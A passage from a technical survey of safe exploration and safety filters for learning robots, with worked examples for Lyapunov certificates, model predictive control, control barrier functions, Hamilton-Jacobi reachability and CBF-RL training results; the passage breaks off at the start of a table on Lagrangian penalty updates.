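Safe Bayesian optimization needs a reset between trials and suits controllers with only a few settings. A robot that learns a model of its dynamics can instead work out how to return to safety on its own. It starts with a small set of states from which a known controller can recover, collects data there, and uses the improved model to prove that it can also recover from states farther out. With a Lyapunov function, this proof requires predicting the robot's motion only one step ahead rather than indefinitely.

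### An energy that falls at every step

If someone pushes a hanging pendulum, friction removes energy until it hangs still again. Nobody has to calculate its path to know where it will end up. A Lyapunov function v applies this reasoning to any robot. It assigns a number to every state s, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The controller π must make this number fall at every step:

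v(f(s, π(s))) < v(s)

where f gives the next state. A level set contains all states with v(s) ≤ c for some number c. Suppose v falls at every state in a level set except the target. A robot that starts there moves to a state with a lower v, which is also in the set, so v falls again. The robot can therefore never leave, and if the dynamics are continuous, v can only settle at zero. This makes the level set part of the region of attraction.

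The condition must hold across the whole level set. A single state where v falls is not necessarily safe, because v might rise at the next state.

Suppose that at each step gravity increases a balancing robot's lean by 20%, and the motor can then remove up to 1 degree. A lean of 3 degrees shrinks to 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 degrees, but a lean of 6 degrees grows to 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. At 5 degrees, gravity adds exactly as much as the motor can remove, so the robot can recover only from smaller leans. An engineer who knew the dynamics could calculate this limit, but a learning robot has to discover it without leaning too far.

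### How the region grows

Berkenkamp and colleagues combine a rough physical model with a Gaussian process that learns the model's errors. For a state s and action a, the Gaussian process gives a predicted next state μ and a standard deviation σ. The Lyapunov value of the next state then lies in the interval

v(μ(s, a)) ± L_v β σ(s, a)

where L_v limits how fast v changes from one state to another. If even the upper end of this interval is below v(s), then v falls despite the model uncertainty.

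A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. To cover the states in between, v must fall by a margin at each grid point:

upper end < v(s) − Lτ, with L = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

L_f and L_π limit how fast the dynamics and the controller's action can change. Moving a distance τ away from a grid point changes v(s) by at most L_v τ and the action by at most L_π τ. Together, the changes in state and action change the next value of v by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ. The margin covers the changes in both v(s) and the next value of v.

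For the balancing robot, L_v = 1, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 1, so L = 3.4. With τ = 0.01 degrees, the margin is 0.034 degrees. The table shows the test with β = 2 and invented standard deviations, which fall to 0.03 after more data.

| Lean now | Predicted next lean | Upper end must be below | Upper end at first | Upper end after more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0° | 2.60° | 2.97° | 2.80° (passes) | 2.66° (passes) |
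| 4.0° | 3.80° | 3.97° | 4.10° (fails) | 3.86° (passes) |
| 4.9° | 4.88° | 4.87° | 5.38° (fails) | 4.94° (fails) |

More data extend the region past 4 degrees, but not to 5. Even with a perfect model, the test would hold only up to 4.83 degrees on this grid and 3.3 degrees on a grid ten times coarser. The test also fails very close to upright, where v is too small to fall by the margin. The algorithm relies on the designer's initial controller there.

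The idealized algorithm looks for the controller with the largest level set that passes, then chooses an experiment. An exploratory action may raise v, as long as the upper end of the interval stays within the level set. Suppose the region extends to 3.5 degrees and the robot leans by 2. If its motor pushes 0.5 degrees the wrong way, the predicted lean is 2.9 degrees. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the upper end is 3.3, so the robot may try this action and can then recover. Among the permitted combinations of state and action, the algorithm picks the one with the widest interval. The robot goes to that state, takes the action and adds the result to its data. The model improves, more grid points pass and the region grows.

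### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem's guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole learning process. Every region the algorithm certifies lies inside the true region of attraction, and no experiment takes the robot out of it. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has also explored at least as much as an ideal learner that starts from the same safe set and can predict the next value of v to within a chosen accuracy.

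These results require a correct limit B on how complicated the model's errors can be, and engineers cannot easily supply this number. The dynamics must be continuous and free of randomness, though the measurements may be noisy. The robot must observe its full state. The exploration result also requires that the robot be able to reach any state in the region.

The designer also has to choose v, which determines the shapes of the level sets. A poor choice can leave most of the true region of attraction uncertified. For a mechanical system, the physical energy is a good candidate. Another is the total future cost of reaching the target. If every step taken outside the target has a positive cost, the remaining total falls by that cost at each step.

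### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright once it tilted past a certain angle. The model of the pendulum's physics used too low a mass and left out friction, so a controller designed from it pushed too weakly, performed poorly and was stable only in a small region. The learned controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

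After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true one. The controller also performed much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

The experiment did not meet all the conditions of the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives a high probability of safety at each state separately rather than at all states together. They also gave up the exploration guarantee, because finding the controller with the largest region is intractable. Their practical version first improves the controller's approximate performance and then computes its region. If the region shrinks, the robot can go back to the previous controller.

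The size of the grid is a more basic obstacle, as it is for SafeOpt. With 100 values per variable, the HoneyBadger's twelve joint angles and twelve joint speeds would give 10⁴⁸ grid points. The check need not run in real time, because a certified controller remains safe in its region for as long as the robot uses it, but no computer could check that many points. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a grid that is fine only where necessary.

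### Plans that end in a safe set

A robot can avoid the grid by checking only the path it is about to take. In model predictive control, it plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action, observes the result and plans again. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, also require every plan to end in a known safe set, where a backup controller can keep the robot indefinitely. A car might be in its safe set when it is driving slowly in the middle of the lane.

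Their algorithm, SafeMPC, has to make sure that the plan works despite model uncertainty. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that contains the true state with high probability. To get the next ellipsoid, it moves the current one according to a straight-line approximation of the physical model and then enlarges it in each direction by

βσ + L₁r²/2 + L₂r

where r is the radius of the current ellipsoid. The first term covers uncertainty about the model's error at the centre. The second covers the curvature that the straight-line approximation misses, and the third covers how much the model's error can vary across the ellipsoid. PILCO's bell curves can understate the risk, but these ellipsoids cannot if β and the constants L₁ and L₂ are correct. They do grow quickly, so each plan includes feedback that steers the robot back towards the predicted path.

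Suppose the robot has a four-step plan that ends in the safe set. It takes the first action and then fails to find a new plan. It can still take the remaining three actions and hand over to the backup controller. A safe continuation therefore always exists, and the probability that the robot ever breaks a constraint is at most δ, however long it operates. (Predictive safety filters, described in the next section, use the same idea to correct the actions of another controller.)

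Koller and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated pendulum, with 25 initial measurements and β again fixed at 2. With one-step plans, the robot could go only one step outside the safe set, so it soon stopped learning much. Four steps worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit in the safe set, and the robot became too cautious. Planning a second trajectory that didn't have to return to the safe set also helped the robot find informative states. Both plans began with the same action, so the robot could still follow the first plan if it had to retreat.

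*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extends the method and applies it to a simulated cart-pole. The return plan was important for avoiding crashes, and the second trajectory was important for completing the task. The extended version also relaxes an assumption by allowing the robot to leave the safe set briefly under the backup controller, as long as it never breaks a constraint.

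### Guaranteeing that the robot explores enough

SafeMPC's theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot explores, since a robot that never leaves its safe set also satisfies it. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) proves that a robot can explore everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy ε, in finite time. The proof assumes the robot knows its own dynamics exactly but not where the obstacles are.

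The algorithm, SageMPC, looks for a place that the robot can reach and return from through states already known to be safe, and where the confidence interval on safety is at least ε wide. Each measurement at such a place provides a minimum amount of information, and a smooth function has only so much to reveal. The number of measurements n therefore has to satisfy

n / (β²γₙ) ≤ C / ε²

where γₙ is the most that n measurements could reveal and C depends on the noise. If β²γₙ stayed constant, halving ε would allow up to four times as many measurements. Since any sufficiently uncertain place will do, the robot can choose one on the way to its goal. It can also plan its next measurement immediately, without going back to the safe set first.

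Some robots cannot explore fully in this way. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can turn only anticlockwise. To learn about an obstacle, it would have to approach the edge of the known safe area, but it could not turn back. The proof therefore excludes such machines, but it covers many cars, wheeled robots and drones, which can approach the edge and retreat.

A simulated car drove around unknown obstacles without hitting any. Its safe set consisted of every known safe place where it could stand still, so its return plan only had to bring it to a stop. In one test the goal was unsafe, and the car stopped at the best place it could safely reach. These tests also used a fixed β of √3 (about 1.7) instead of the value from the proof.

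### When the robot doesn't know its own dynamics

When the dynamics are unknown, the robot cannot be sure of reaching the place where it wants to take a measurement. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by requiring each plan to keep the robot safe and return it to the safe set under every dynamics function within the confidence bounds. But the plan only has to lead to an informative state under at least one of these functions.

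If the robot reaches that state, it gets the intended measurement. If it ends up far from the planned path, the model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the recorded data help correct it. Suppose, for example, that an error can grow by at most 20% per step and that the model is accurate to 1 cm everywhere on the path. Without noise, the robot can be at most 26 cm from its planned position after ten steps. If it is farther away, the model must have been off by more than 1 cm at some point. After 30 steps, this limit is almost 12 m, so a deviation is much less informative in a long plan.

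The resulting algorithm, SageDynX, needs no resets. With high probability it never breaks a constraint, and after a finite time it finds a controller close to the best one it could have reached safely. The gap between the two depends on the noise and is measured by rewards over only a fixed number of steps. Like SafeOpt, SageDynX cannot find good controllers that are separated from its starting point by unsafe ones.

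Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated racing car and a simulated drone with unknown aerodynamic effects. They compared it with a method that did not learn and another that explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before attempting the task. SageDynX's total deviation from the path of a controller that knew the dynamics was about a tenth of theirs.

The experiments again departed from the theory. The software represents the possible dynamics with a limited number of functions drawn from the Gaussian process, and the proof requires an extra safety margin to cover the functions that were not drawn. Prajapat and colleagues left out this margin and adjusted the number of functions until the approximation was good enough to satisfy the constraints. That is easy in a simulator, but on a new robot an engineer would have to choose the number before knowing whether it was sufficient.

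The table compares the four approaches. All of them also require a limit such as B, and all were simulated.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the robot learns | Computation | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Lyapunov function and a controller that works near the target | Dynamics | Check of the whole grid for each new controller | Pendulum, 2 state variables |
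| Koller and colleagues (SafeMPC) | Safe set, backup controller and rough physical model | Dynamics | One planning problem per action | Cart-pole, 4 state variables |
| Prajapat and colleagues (SageMPC) | Exact dynamics and initial safe set | Which places are safe | At most 259 ms per plan for the car | Wheeled robot, 5 state variables |
| Prajapat and colleagues (SageDynX) | Limit on disturbances and a set that is safe under all plausible dynamics | Dynamics | About 32 ms per plan for the car | Drone, 6 state variables |

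Planning is fast enough for some robots to use while moving, but six state variables is still far fewer than a legged robot has. Removing the grid does not remove the need for data, either. For a common kernel, Prajapat and colleagues prove that any algorithm with a guarantee like SageDynX's needs at least on the order of

(s²/ε²) × (log(B/ε))^(d/2)

measurements, where s² is the noise variance and d is the number of state variables. Since d is in the exponent, a faster computer would not be enough to extend these guarantees to a humanoid. The designer would have to know more about its dynamics in advance.

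### Learning how random the robot's motion is

Gusts of wind or patches of ice can make the same action lead to different results. Berkenkamp et al. and Koller et al. assume this does not happen, and SageDynX assumes a strict limit on the disturbance. The 2026 method of Shinde et al. allows for skidding but requires the robot to know the probabilities beforehand.

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, learn how a robot's random motion depends on its controller. A few numbers describe each controller, as in safe Bayesian optimization. The robot runs a controller several times and records how its positions and speeds vary. The algorithm then estimates the probability that the robot is in the allowed region at a given time, and the probability that it ends somewhere from which it can be reset. A statistical model extends both estimates to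 similar controllers, with confidence bounds. The robot may try a new controller only if the lower bounds on both probabilities are high enough, and it picks the qualifying controller whose estimates are most uncertain. The method needs only one safe controller to start.

The safety requirement limits the probability of leaving the allowed region at each step, so the probability of leaving it at some point during a run can be higher than that limit.

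The guarantee also requires many repetitions. For N rounds of exploration, the number of runs in each round must grow at least as fast as

N^((2ν + d)/(2ν − d))

where ν measures how smooth the dynamics are. With d = 4 and ν = 7, the exponent is 1.8. Ignoring constants, 1,000 rounds would then take about 250,000 runs each, which is possible in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving in a square area with strong disturbances in one part. They ran 1,000 rounds and estimated the probabilities from 200 simulated runs, which took less than 32 minutes in total. When they required a 90% probability of safety, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70, compared with 0.002 when they imposed no limit. An error of 0.70 is very large, since guessing 50% every time would give at most 0.25. However, they measured it over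 the whole range of controllers, most of which the cautious learner had never tried. The model predicts a safety probability near zero far from its data, so most of these errors probably led it to reject safe controllers rather than accept dangerous ones. They left tests on physical robots, and disturbances that cause sudden jumps, for later work.

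## Safety filters that correct dangerous actions

The methods in the previous section build safety into the learning algorithm. A safety filter is a separate component that can work with any learner. It checks each action the learner proposes just before the action reaches the motors. If the action is safe, the filter passes it on. If not, the filter replaces it, usually with the nearest safe action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, note that the same filter could overrule either a learning algorithm or a student driver. They also point out that a filter is generally easier to find than a good controller, because it only has to keep the robot safe, not do the task well.

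*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, a monitor that checks whether a proposed action is acceptable, and a rule for intervening. As the first section explained, a robot that starts in a state where the fallback policy works stays safe as long as every accepted action keeps it in such a state.

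Suppose a car is 5 m from a wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second. At speed v and braking rate b, it needs v²/(2b) = 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m to stop, so if it brakes now it will stop 1 m from the wall. But the learning controller hasn't yet been trained to avoid walls, and its next command is to accelerate. Engineers have three main ways to build a filter that limits how much of that acceleration is allowed.

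### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is positive inside a safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the car, a suitable function is

h = D − v²/(2b)

where D is the distance to the wall. This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, so here h = 1 m. The filter accepts an action a in state s only if

ḣ(s, a) ≥ −η h(s)

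where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and η is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that meets this condition keeps the robot in the safe set.

When the learner's action fails the test, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

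minimize ‖a − a_learner‖² subject to ḣ(s, a) ≥ −η h(s)

For most robots ḣ is a straight-line function of the action, so the condition has the form g · a ≥ c. If the motors have no limits, the answer is then a formula that takes almost no time to compute:

a = a_learner + (c − g · a_learner) g / ‖g‖²

For the car, let a be its acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Then ḣ = −v(1 + a/b), and the condition becomes a ≤ b(ηh/v − 1). With η = 1, this gives a ≤ 2 × (1/4 − 1) = −1.5, so the filter replaces any proposal to accelerate with braking at 1.5 m/s². With η = 4, the limit is zero, so the car may coast now but will have to brake harder later.

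The difficult part is finding h. For the car, the distance D does not work directly because the pedals have no immediate effect on how fast D changes. They change the speed, which affects D later. One remedy is a condition on the second derivative of D, known as an exponential control barrier function. With both of its constants set to 1 per second, a reasonable choice, the condition requires the car to brake at 3 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver.

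Ames and colleagues describe a construction that respects such limits. The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking or a swerve, and defines h(s) as the smallest safety margin the robot would have during that manoeuvre. Full braking gives the formula for the car above. Inside the safe set, the manoeuvre always passes the filter's test, so the filter always has at least one action available. For a complicated robot, however, computing h requires simulating the manoeuvre from every state that matters, and the filter also requires a calculation of how h changes from one state to the next.

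### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the states from which the robot can still avoid failure, whichever manoeuvre that takes. The designer supplies a function l(s) that measures the distance to failure. The method then finds

V(s) = max over all ways of acting of (min over all future times of l)

which is the closest the robot must come to failure if it does its best from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. A car travelling at 4 m/s that is 3.5 m from the wall has l = 3.5 m but V = −0.5 m.

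A computer can find V by working backwards on a grid of states. It starts with V = l and repeatedly applies

V(s) ← min( l(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) )

where f gives the next state and w is a disturbance from a set that the designer allows for. After one round, V takes account of dangers one step away, and after two rounds, of dangers two steps away. The rounds continue until V stops changing. The calculation treats the disturbance as an opponent that always does the most harmful thing it can.

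The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, so this filter can intervene less than any other. In its simplest form, it does nothing while V is positive and applies the safest action when V reaches zero. If the learner accelerates the car at 2 m/s², the filter waits 0.12 seconds and then brakes fully. Wang and colleagues warn that such a filter switches on and off rapidly, causing jerky motion, if the learner keeps heading for the edge of the safe set. A control barrier function corrects more smoothly because it starts earlier.

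The grid limits this approach to simple robots, as it does Berkenkamp and colleagues' method. One of Wang and colleagues' test problems, a car on a small race track, has five state variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. A grid with 50 values per variable would have about 300 million points.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids calculating a safe set in advance. At every step it looks for a backup plan that begins with the learner's action, or as close to it as possible:

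minimize ‖a₀ − a_learner‖ over plans a₀, a₁, …, a_{N−1}

subject to every planned state and action staying within the limits, and the last state lying in a known safe set

The filter applies only the plan's first action, a₀, and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the old plan into the safe set, as Koller and colleagues' SafeMPC does.

For the car, the safe set could be all states in which it is standing still in front of the wall. Suppose the filter plans in steps of 0.1 seconds and the learner keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s². After one such step, the car would be moving at 4.2 m/s, 4.59 m from the wall, with a stopping distance of 4.41 m. It would still have a backup plan, so the filter allows the acceleration. At the next step, the filter replaces the proposed acceleration with the nearest action that has a backup plan, which is braking at 1.13 m/s².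 After that, it has to brake fully. The plan must also be long enough for the car to stop. Stopping from 4.2 m/s takes 21 steps, so a filter that plans 20 steps ahead would have rejected the first action and braked fully at once.

The table shows how the filters respond to a learner that keeps proposing 2 m/s².

| Filter | What the car does | Calculation in advance | Calculation at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
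| Control barrier function, η = 1 | Brakes at 1.5 m/s² at once, then gradually harder | Finding h | One small optimization |
| Hamilton-Jacobi with switching | Accelerates for 0.12 s, then brakes fully | V at every grid point | Looking up a value |
| Predictive, 0.1 s steps | Accelerates for one step, brakes at 1.13 m/s² for one step, then brakes fully | A small safe set to end in | A complete backup plan |

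Wang and colleagues recommend choosing between the first two mainly by the number of state variables and whether the designer can write down the dynamics. Hamilton-Jacobi grids suit small systems with known equations, where they give the best approximation of the largest safe set. For bigger systems, a neural network can approximate h or V, and if the designer has only a simulator, reinforcement learning can estimate V from simulated runs. An approximate V may be positive at a state where the robot can no longer avoid failure, so these filters need testing before use.

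### Why a filter needs a bound on model error

All three filters rely on the car braking at 2 m/s². If it actually brakes at 1.5 m/s², it needs 4²/(2 × 1.5) = 5.33 m to stop. Even if the filter works as designed and the car brakes fully from the start, it hits the wall at 1 m/s.

The filter therefore needs a bound on its model's error and must plan for the worst case within that bound. The table uses invented measurements and the confidence bound from the first section with β = 2.

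| What the designer or robot knows about the brakes | Weakest braking to allow for | Stopping distance from 4 m/s | Margin at 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 3 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 8.00 m | None, 3 m too close |
| A few tests: 2 m/s², standard deviation 0.2 | 1.6 m/s² | 5.00 m | Exactly zero |
| Many tests: 2 m/s², standard deviation 0.05 | 1.9 m/s² | 4.21 m | 0.79 m |
| Many tests on a wet floor: 1.5 m/s², standard deviation 0.05 | 1.4 m/s² | 5.71 m | None, 0.71 m too close |

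The first row shows why filters are often criticized as too conservative. The car's brakes can slow it at 2 m/s², so it could safely do 4.5 m/s at this distance, but a filter that allows for braking as weak as 1 m/s² limits it to 3.2 m/s. Data can make the filter less conservative by tightening the bound, as in the third row, but can also correctly make it stricter, as in the fourth. However, the filter doesn't direct the car to collect these data. If the learner only ever brakes gently, there may never be enough data to determine how well the brakes work.

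Wabersich and Zeilinger build the bound into the backup plan. Their filter tightens the limits progressively for later steps, leaving room for prediction errors to accumulate, and keeps the plan away from states where the model is too uncertain. They tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185, starting with a little data from near the bottom. The limits on planned states were 2% tighter after one step and 38% tighter after 20. The learner mastered the task in eight episodes, or 30 seconds, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits. The proof shows that, for any amount of tightening, the filter is safe if the model error is small enough. It doesn't give a convenient figure for how small, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding it by running many simulations.

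*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) combines Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a Gaussian process. As in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, the Gaussian process learns the errors of a rough physical model. The reachability calculation uses the worst error within the 95% confidence interval at each state. As the robot collects data, the framework recalculates the intervals and the safe set.

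A recalculation can take seconds or minutes, and the current model may be wrong in the meantime. The framework therefore also compares each new measurement with the interval. If the probability that the interval is correct at the current state falls below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over, even when V is still well above zero, and moves the robot towards states with a higher V, where there is more room for error. Fisac and colleagues prove that this works as long as the intervals are correct along one contour line of V between the robot and the edge of the safe set, because the fallback policy can then stop the robot from crossing that line.

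They tested the framework on real quadrotors that learned to follow a changing target height between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 m up. In the first test, all the learner's settings started at zero, so the quadrotor dropped. The filter applied full thrust near the floor and stopped the fall. The learner kept sending the quadrotor back down, and the filter kept interrupting, until the learner managed to climb after about 40 seconds. After a minute the quadrotor was roughly following the target, and it never crashed during the test.

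In the second test, the quadrotor updated its model during flight. The first update used only 10 seconds of data and produced a safe set that was too large. New measurements soon failed to match the model, so the fallback policy repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the floor. An update based on 20 seconds of data produced a safe set larger than the initial one but smaller than the one from the first update, and the quadrotor resumed its task with more freedom than at the start.

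In the third test, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor, but the model did not include the fan. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check on new measurements, but with the check it detected the discrepancy and stayed away from the disturbed air.

These are some of the clearest hardware results for filters that protect a robot while it learns, but the problem was small. A separate controller kept the quadrotor level, so the filter handled only two state variables, height and vertical speed. The 95% confidence level also applies to each state separately. Fisac and colleagues describe a stronger check that covers a whole contour at once, but it took too much computation to use in flight.

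### When no action passes

A cautious filter may have to reject every action. In the first row of the brake table, the car is already 3 m too close, and even full braking fails the test.

A predictive filter can follow the rest of its last plan if its bound on model error was right when it made the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem that penalizes exceeding the robot's limits instead of forbidding it. This problem always has a solution, and following it leads the robot back to states where the original filter works. Control barrier functions can also bring a robot back after a small error, because their condition forces h to rise when it is negative. This requires spare motor or braking power, so it can't help a car that is already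 braking as hard as it can.

Most methods for unknown dynamics assume that the designer can supply a fallback policy for such moments. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, do without one by gathering data at exactly the moment when the filter gets stuck. A Gaussian process predicts ḣ for each action, with a lower and an upper confidence bound. The filter accepts an action if

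lower bound of ḣ(s, a) ≥ −η h(s) + ε/2

where ε/2 is a reserve that makes the filter run out of options while the robot is still some way from the edge. If no action passes, the robot takes the one with the highest upper bound, measures what happens, updates the model and tries the test again.

Suppose a car has hardly used its brakes, and an action passes the test only if the lower bound on ḣ is at least −0.8 m/s. The model predicts that ḣ will be between −3 and −1 for light braking and between −3 and 3 for full braking, so neither passes. The car brakes fully for an instant because full braking has the higher upper bound. If the measurement narrows the interval for full braking to between −0.5 and 0.5, full braking passes and the filter can work normally again. Testing light braking would have wasted time and distance, because even its upper bound of −1 is too low to pass.

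The proof assumes that in every state some action satisfies the true condition with a margin of ε. As in the proof for SageMPC, measurements can reveal only so much, so the filter must find an acceptable action after at most N of them. The robot has to complete these measurements before it uses up its reserve, so the time Δt between them must satisfy

Δt < ε / (L × N)

where L limits how fast the safety margin can shrink. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its text says that faster sampling is safer.) N grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε means measuring at least eight times as often.

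Capone and colleagues simulated a car with cruise control and a quadrotor. The car started with no model of its dynamics beyond ten data points, used only to set up the kernel. With measurements every 10 microseconds, 2,500 times as often as the HoneyBadger makes decisions, neither left its safe set. The filter worked without further exploration after about six seconds for the car and two for the quadrotor. At lower sampling rates some runs failed, though fewer than when the robot took random actions while the filter was stuck.

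The method doesn't need a model, but it still requires prior knowledge. The designer must supply an h that is valid for the true dynamics, along with ε and a limit B on how complicated the dynamics can be. For the car near the wall, a valid h depends on how well the brakes work, which is what the car is supposed to learn. The designer can use a pessimistic guess, such as the rule in the cruise-control test that the car should stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, but someone has to know that the guess is pessimistic enough.

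### Training with a filter and then removing it

Interventions also affect what the learner learns. Fisac and colleagues noticed that frequent interruptions slowed their quadrotor's learning, because its algorithm learned only from the results of its own commands and the filter kept replacing those commands. A learner may also come to rely on the filter. If the filter always turns the car away from the wall, the learner receives no penalty for driving at it.

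Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured this effect while developing a method for humanoid robots. They wanted a controller that needs no filter after training, because a filter on a real humanoid would have to run very quickly and depend on noisy estimates of the robot's state. During training in a simulator, a control barrier function corrects every unsafe action. The reward also includes a penalty

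min(g · a_learner − c, 0) + exp(−‖a_learner − a_safe‖²/w²) − 1

The first part of the penalty grows with the margin by which the proposed action fails the test. The second grows with the size of the filter's correction, at a rate set by w, but never exceeds 1. The learner therefore receives a penalty when the filter corrects its action, even though the outcome is safe.

They first trained a simulated robot to reach a goal on a flat surface without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows how often it succeeded in 1,000 new environments.

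| Used in training | Success with a filter | Success without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

A learner trained with only a filter did worse when run without it than one that had never had a filter. The penalty almost eliminated this problem. It also accounts for most of the final performance, since adding the filter to the penalty during training raised success without a filter by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The filter made more difference when random disturbances affected the robot's motion (91.7% against 87.6%). It also prevented violations during training and made learning faster.

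Yang and colleagues then trained a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it on the real robot without a filter. For obstacles, h was the distance to the nearest obstacle, which the robot located with a camera. When an operator commanded the robot to walk into an obstacle, it changed its speed to avoid a collision. For stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, because robots tend to catch their toes there. The G1 could not see the stairs and relied on its joint sensors. It climbed steps 30 cm high, on which a controller trained without the method stumbled. It also climbed several outdoor staircases.

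The guarantee no longer applies once the filter is removed, because the proof covers a simplified robot whose actions pass through the filter. On the real G1, nothing checks the neural network's actions, and the network has only learned to act as if the filter were there. In the flat-surface test, about 7% of runs failed without the filter, compared with 1% with it. Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for the G1, so the hardware tests show that the method can work but not how reliable it is. In Brunke and colleagues' terms, the finished controller has dropped to Level I, where training encourages safety but nothing enforces it. All the trial and error also took place in a simulator, where a fall does no damage.

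Another option is to keep the filter and teach the learner to expect it. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes filter-aware planning, in which the robot predicts when the filter would intervene and chooses its actions accordingly. This preserves the guarantee, but the robot must run the filter for as long as it operates.

### Delays and contact

The conditions for control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi filters apply at each instant, but a digital controller holds each command until its next update. Suppose the car is at 4 m/s with a margin of 0.1 m, and a switching filter checks it every 0.1 seconds. The margin is positive, so the filter lets the learner accelerate at 2 m/s². By the next check, the car is 0.72 m too close to stop. To prevent this, the filter would have to intervene at any margin below 0.82 m. If it checked every 0.01 seconds, a threshold of 0.08 m would be enough.

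Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a robot that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. After k steps of length Δt,

h ≥ (1 − ηΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ/(ηΔt)

where h₀ is the starting value and μ is the largest error from treating h as changing at a constant rate during a step. This error shrinks faster than Δt, so the last term disappears as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of up to 0.01 seconds short enough for typical simulations. The result covers the moments at which the filter checks the robot, and what happens in between needs a separate argument.

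Old sensor data have a similar effect. If the car's position estimate is 0.2 seconds old, the car is 0.8 m closer to the wall than the filter assumes, which uses up most of its 1 m margin. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists fresh state estimates and justified error bounds among the requirements for a filter, along with corrections the robot can carry out and a fallback for when the optimization fails.

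Contact is harder to handle because a control barrier function relies on h changing gradually, and the sudden change in motion when a foot hits the ground can take h from positive to negative in an instant. Ames and colleagues say designers can include the impact in the model as a sudden change of state. In their example, a simulated two-legged robot, DURUS, walks across stepping stones. Two barrier functions keep its swinging foot inside one circle and outside another throughout the step, and the gap between the circles meets the ground where the stone is. This lets the robot control where its foot lands, but the designer has to know the stone's position and the effect of the impact.

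A robot that handles unfamiliar objects knows neither. Shinde and colleagues observe that most work on safe control treats safety as avoiding collisions, which leaves out tasks that require touching things. A household robot that pushes a jar along a shelf, for example, cannot see how heavy the jar is or how easily it tips over. They demonstrated their method, described earlier, on a robot arm doing such tasks.

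Even with a perfect model, a filter prevents only the failures its designer described. The G1's barrier function for stairs measures the distance from its toe to the next step, so the robot could satisfy this function at every moment and still slip on a wet stair.

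## Learning from penalties, danger estimates and recovery policies

A safety filter needs a description of danger in advance, in the form of a function, a model or a backup plan. Such a description is very hard to write for a robot that uses a camera to pull one block out of a cluster without toppling the others. With the methods in this section, the designer only has to provide a signal that indicates when something has gone wrong, and a neural network learns the rest from data. But the data usually have to include some failures.

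### Penalties that adjust themselves

The Lagrangian method, introduced with the formal definitions, maximizes the average reward minus λ times the amount by which the average cost J_c exceeds the budget d. After each round of training, the algorithm measures J_c and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c − d))

where α is a step size. Methods that improve the controller and the weight together in this way are known as primal-dual methods.

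Suppose the budget is 25, α is 0.02, the weight λ starts at 0 and the first controller has an average cost of 35. The weight rises to 0.02 × (35 − 25) = 0.2. Suppose also that each extra unit of cost lets the robot gain one extra unit of reward, so risks are worthwhile while λ is below 1, and that a round of training changes the average cost by 20 × (1 − λ). The cost then rises by 16 to 51, and the weight rises by 0.02 × 26 to 0.72. The table continues the example, with a modified update in its last two columns.

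| Round | Cost | New weight | Cost, modified update | New weight, modified update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
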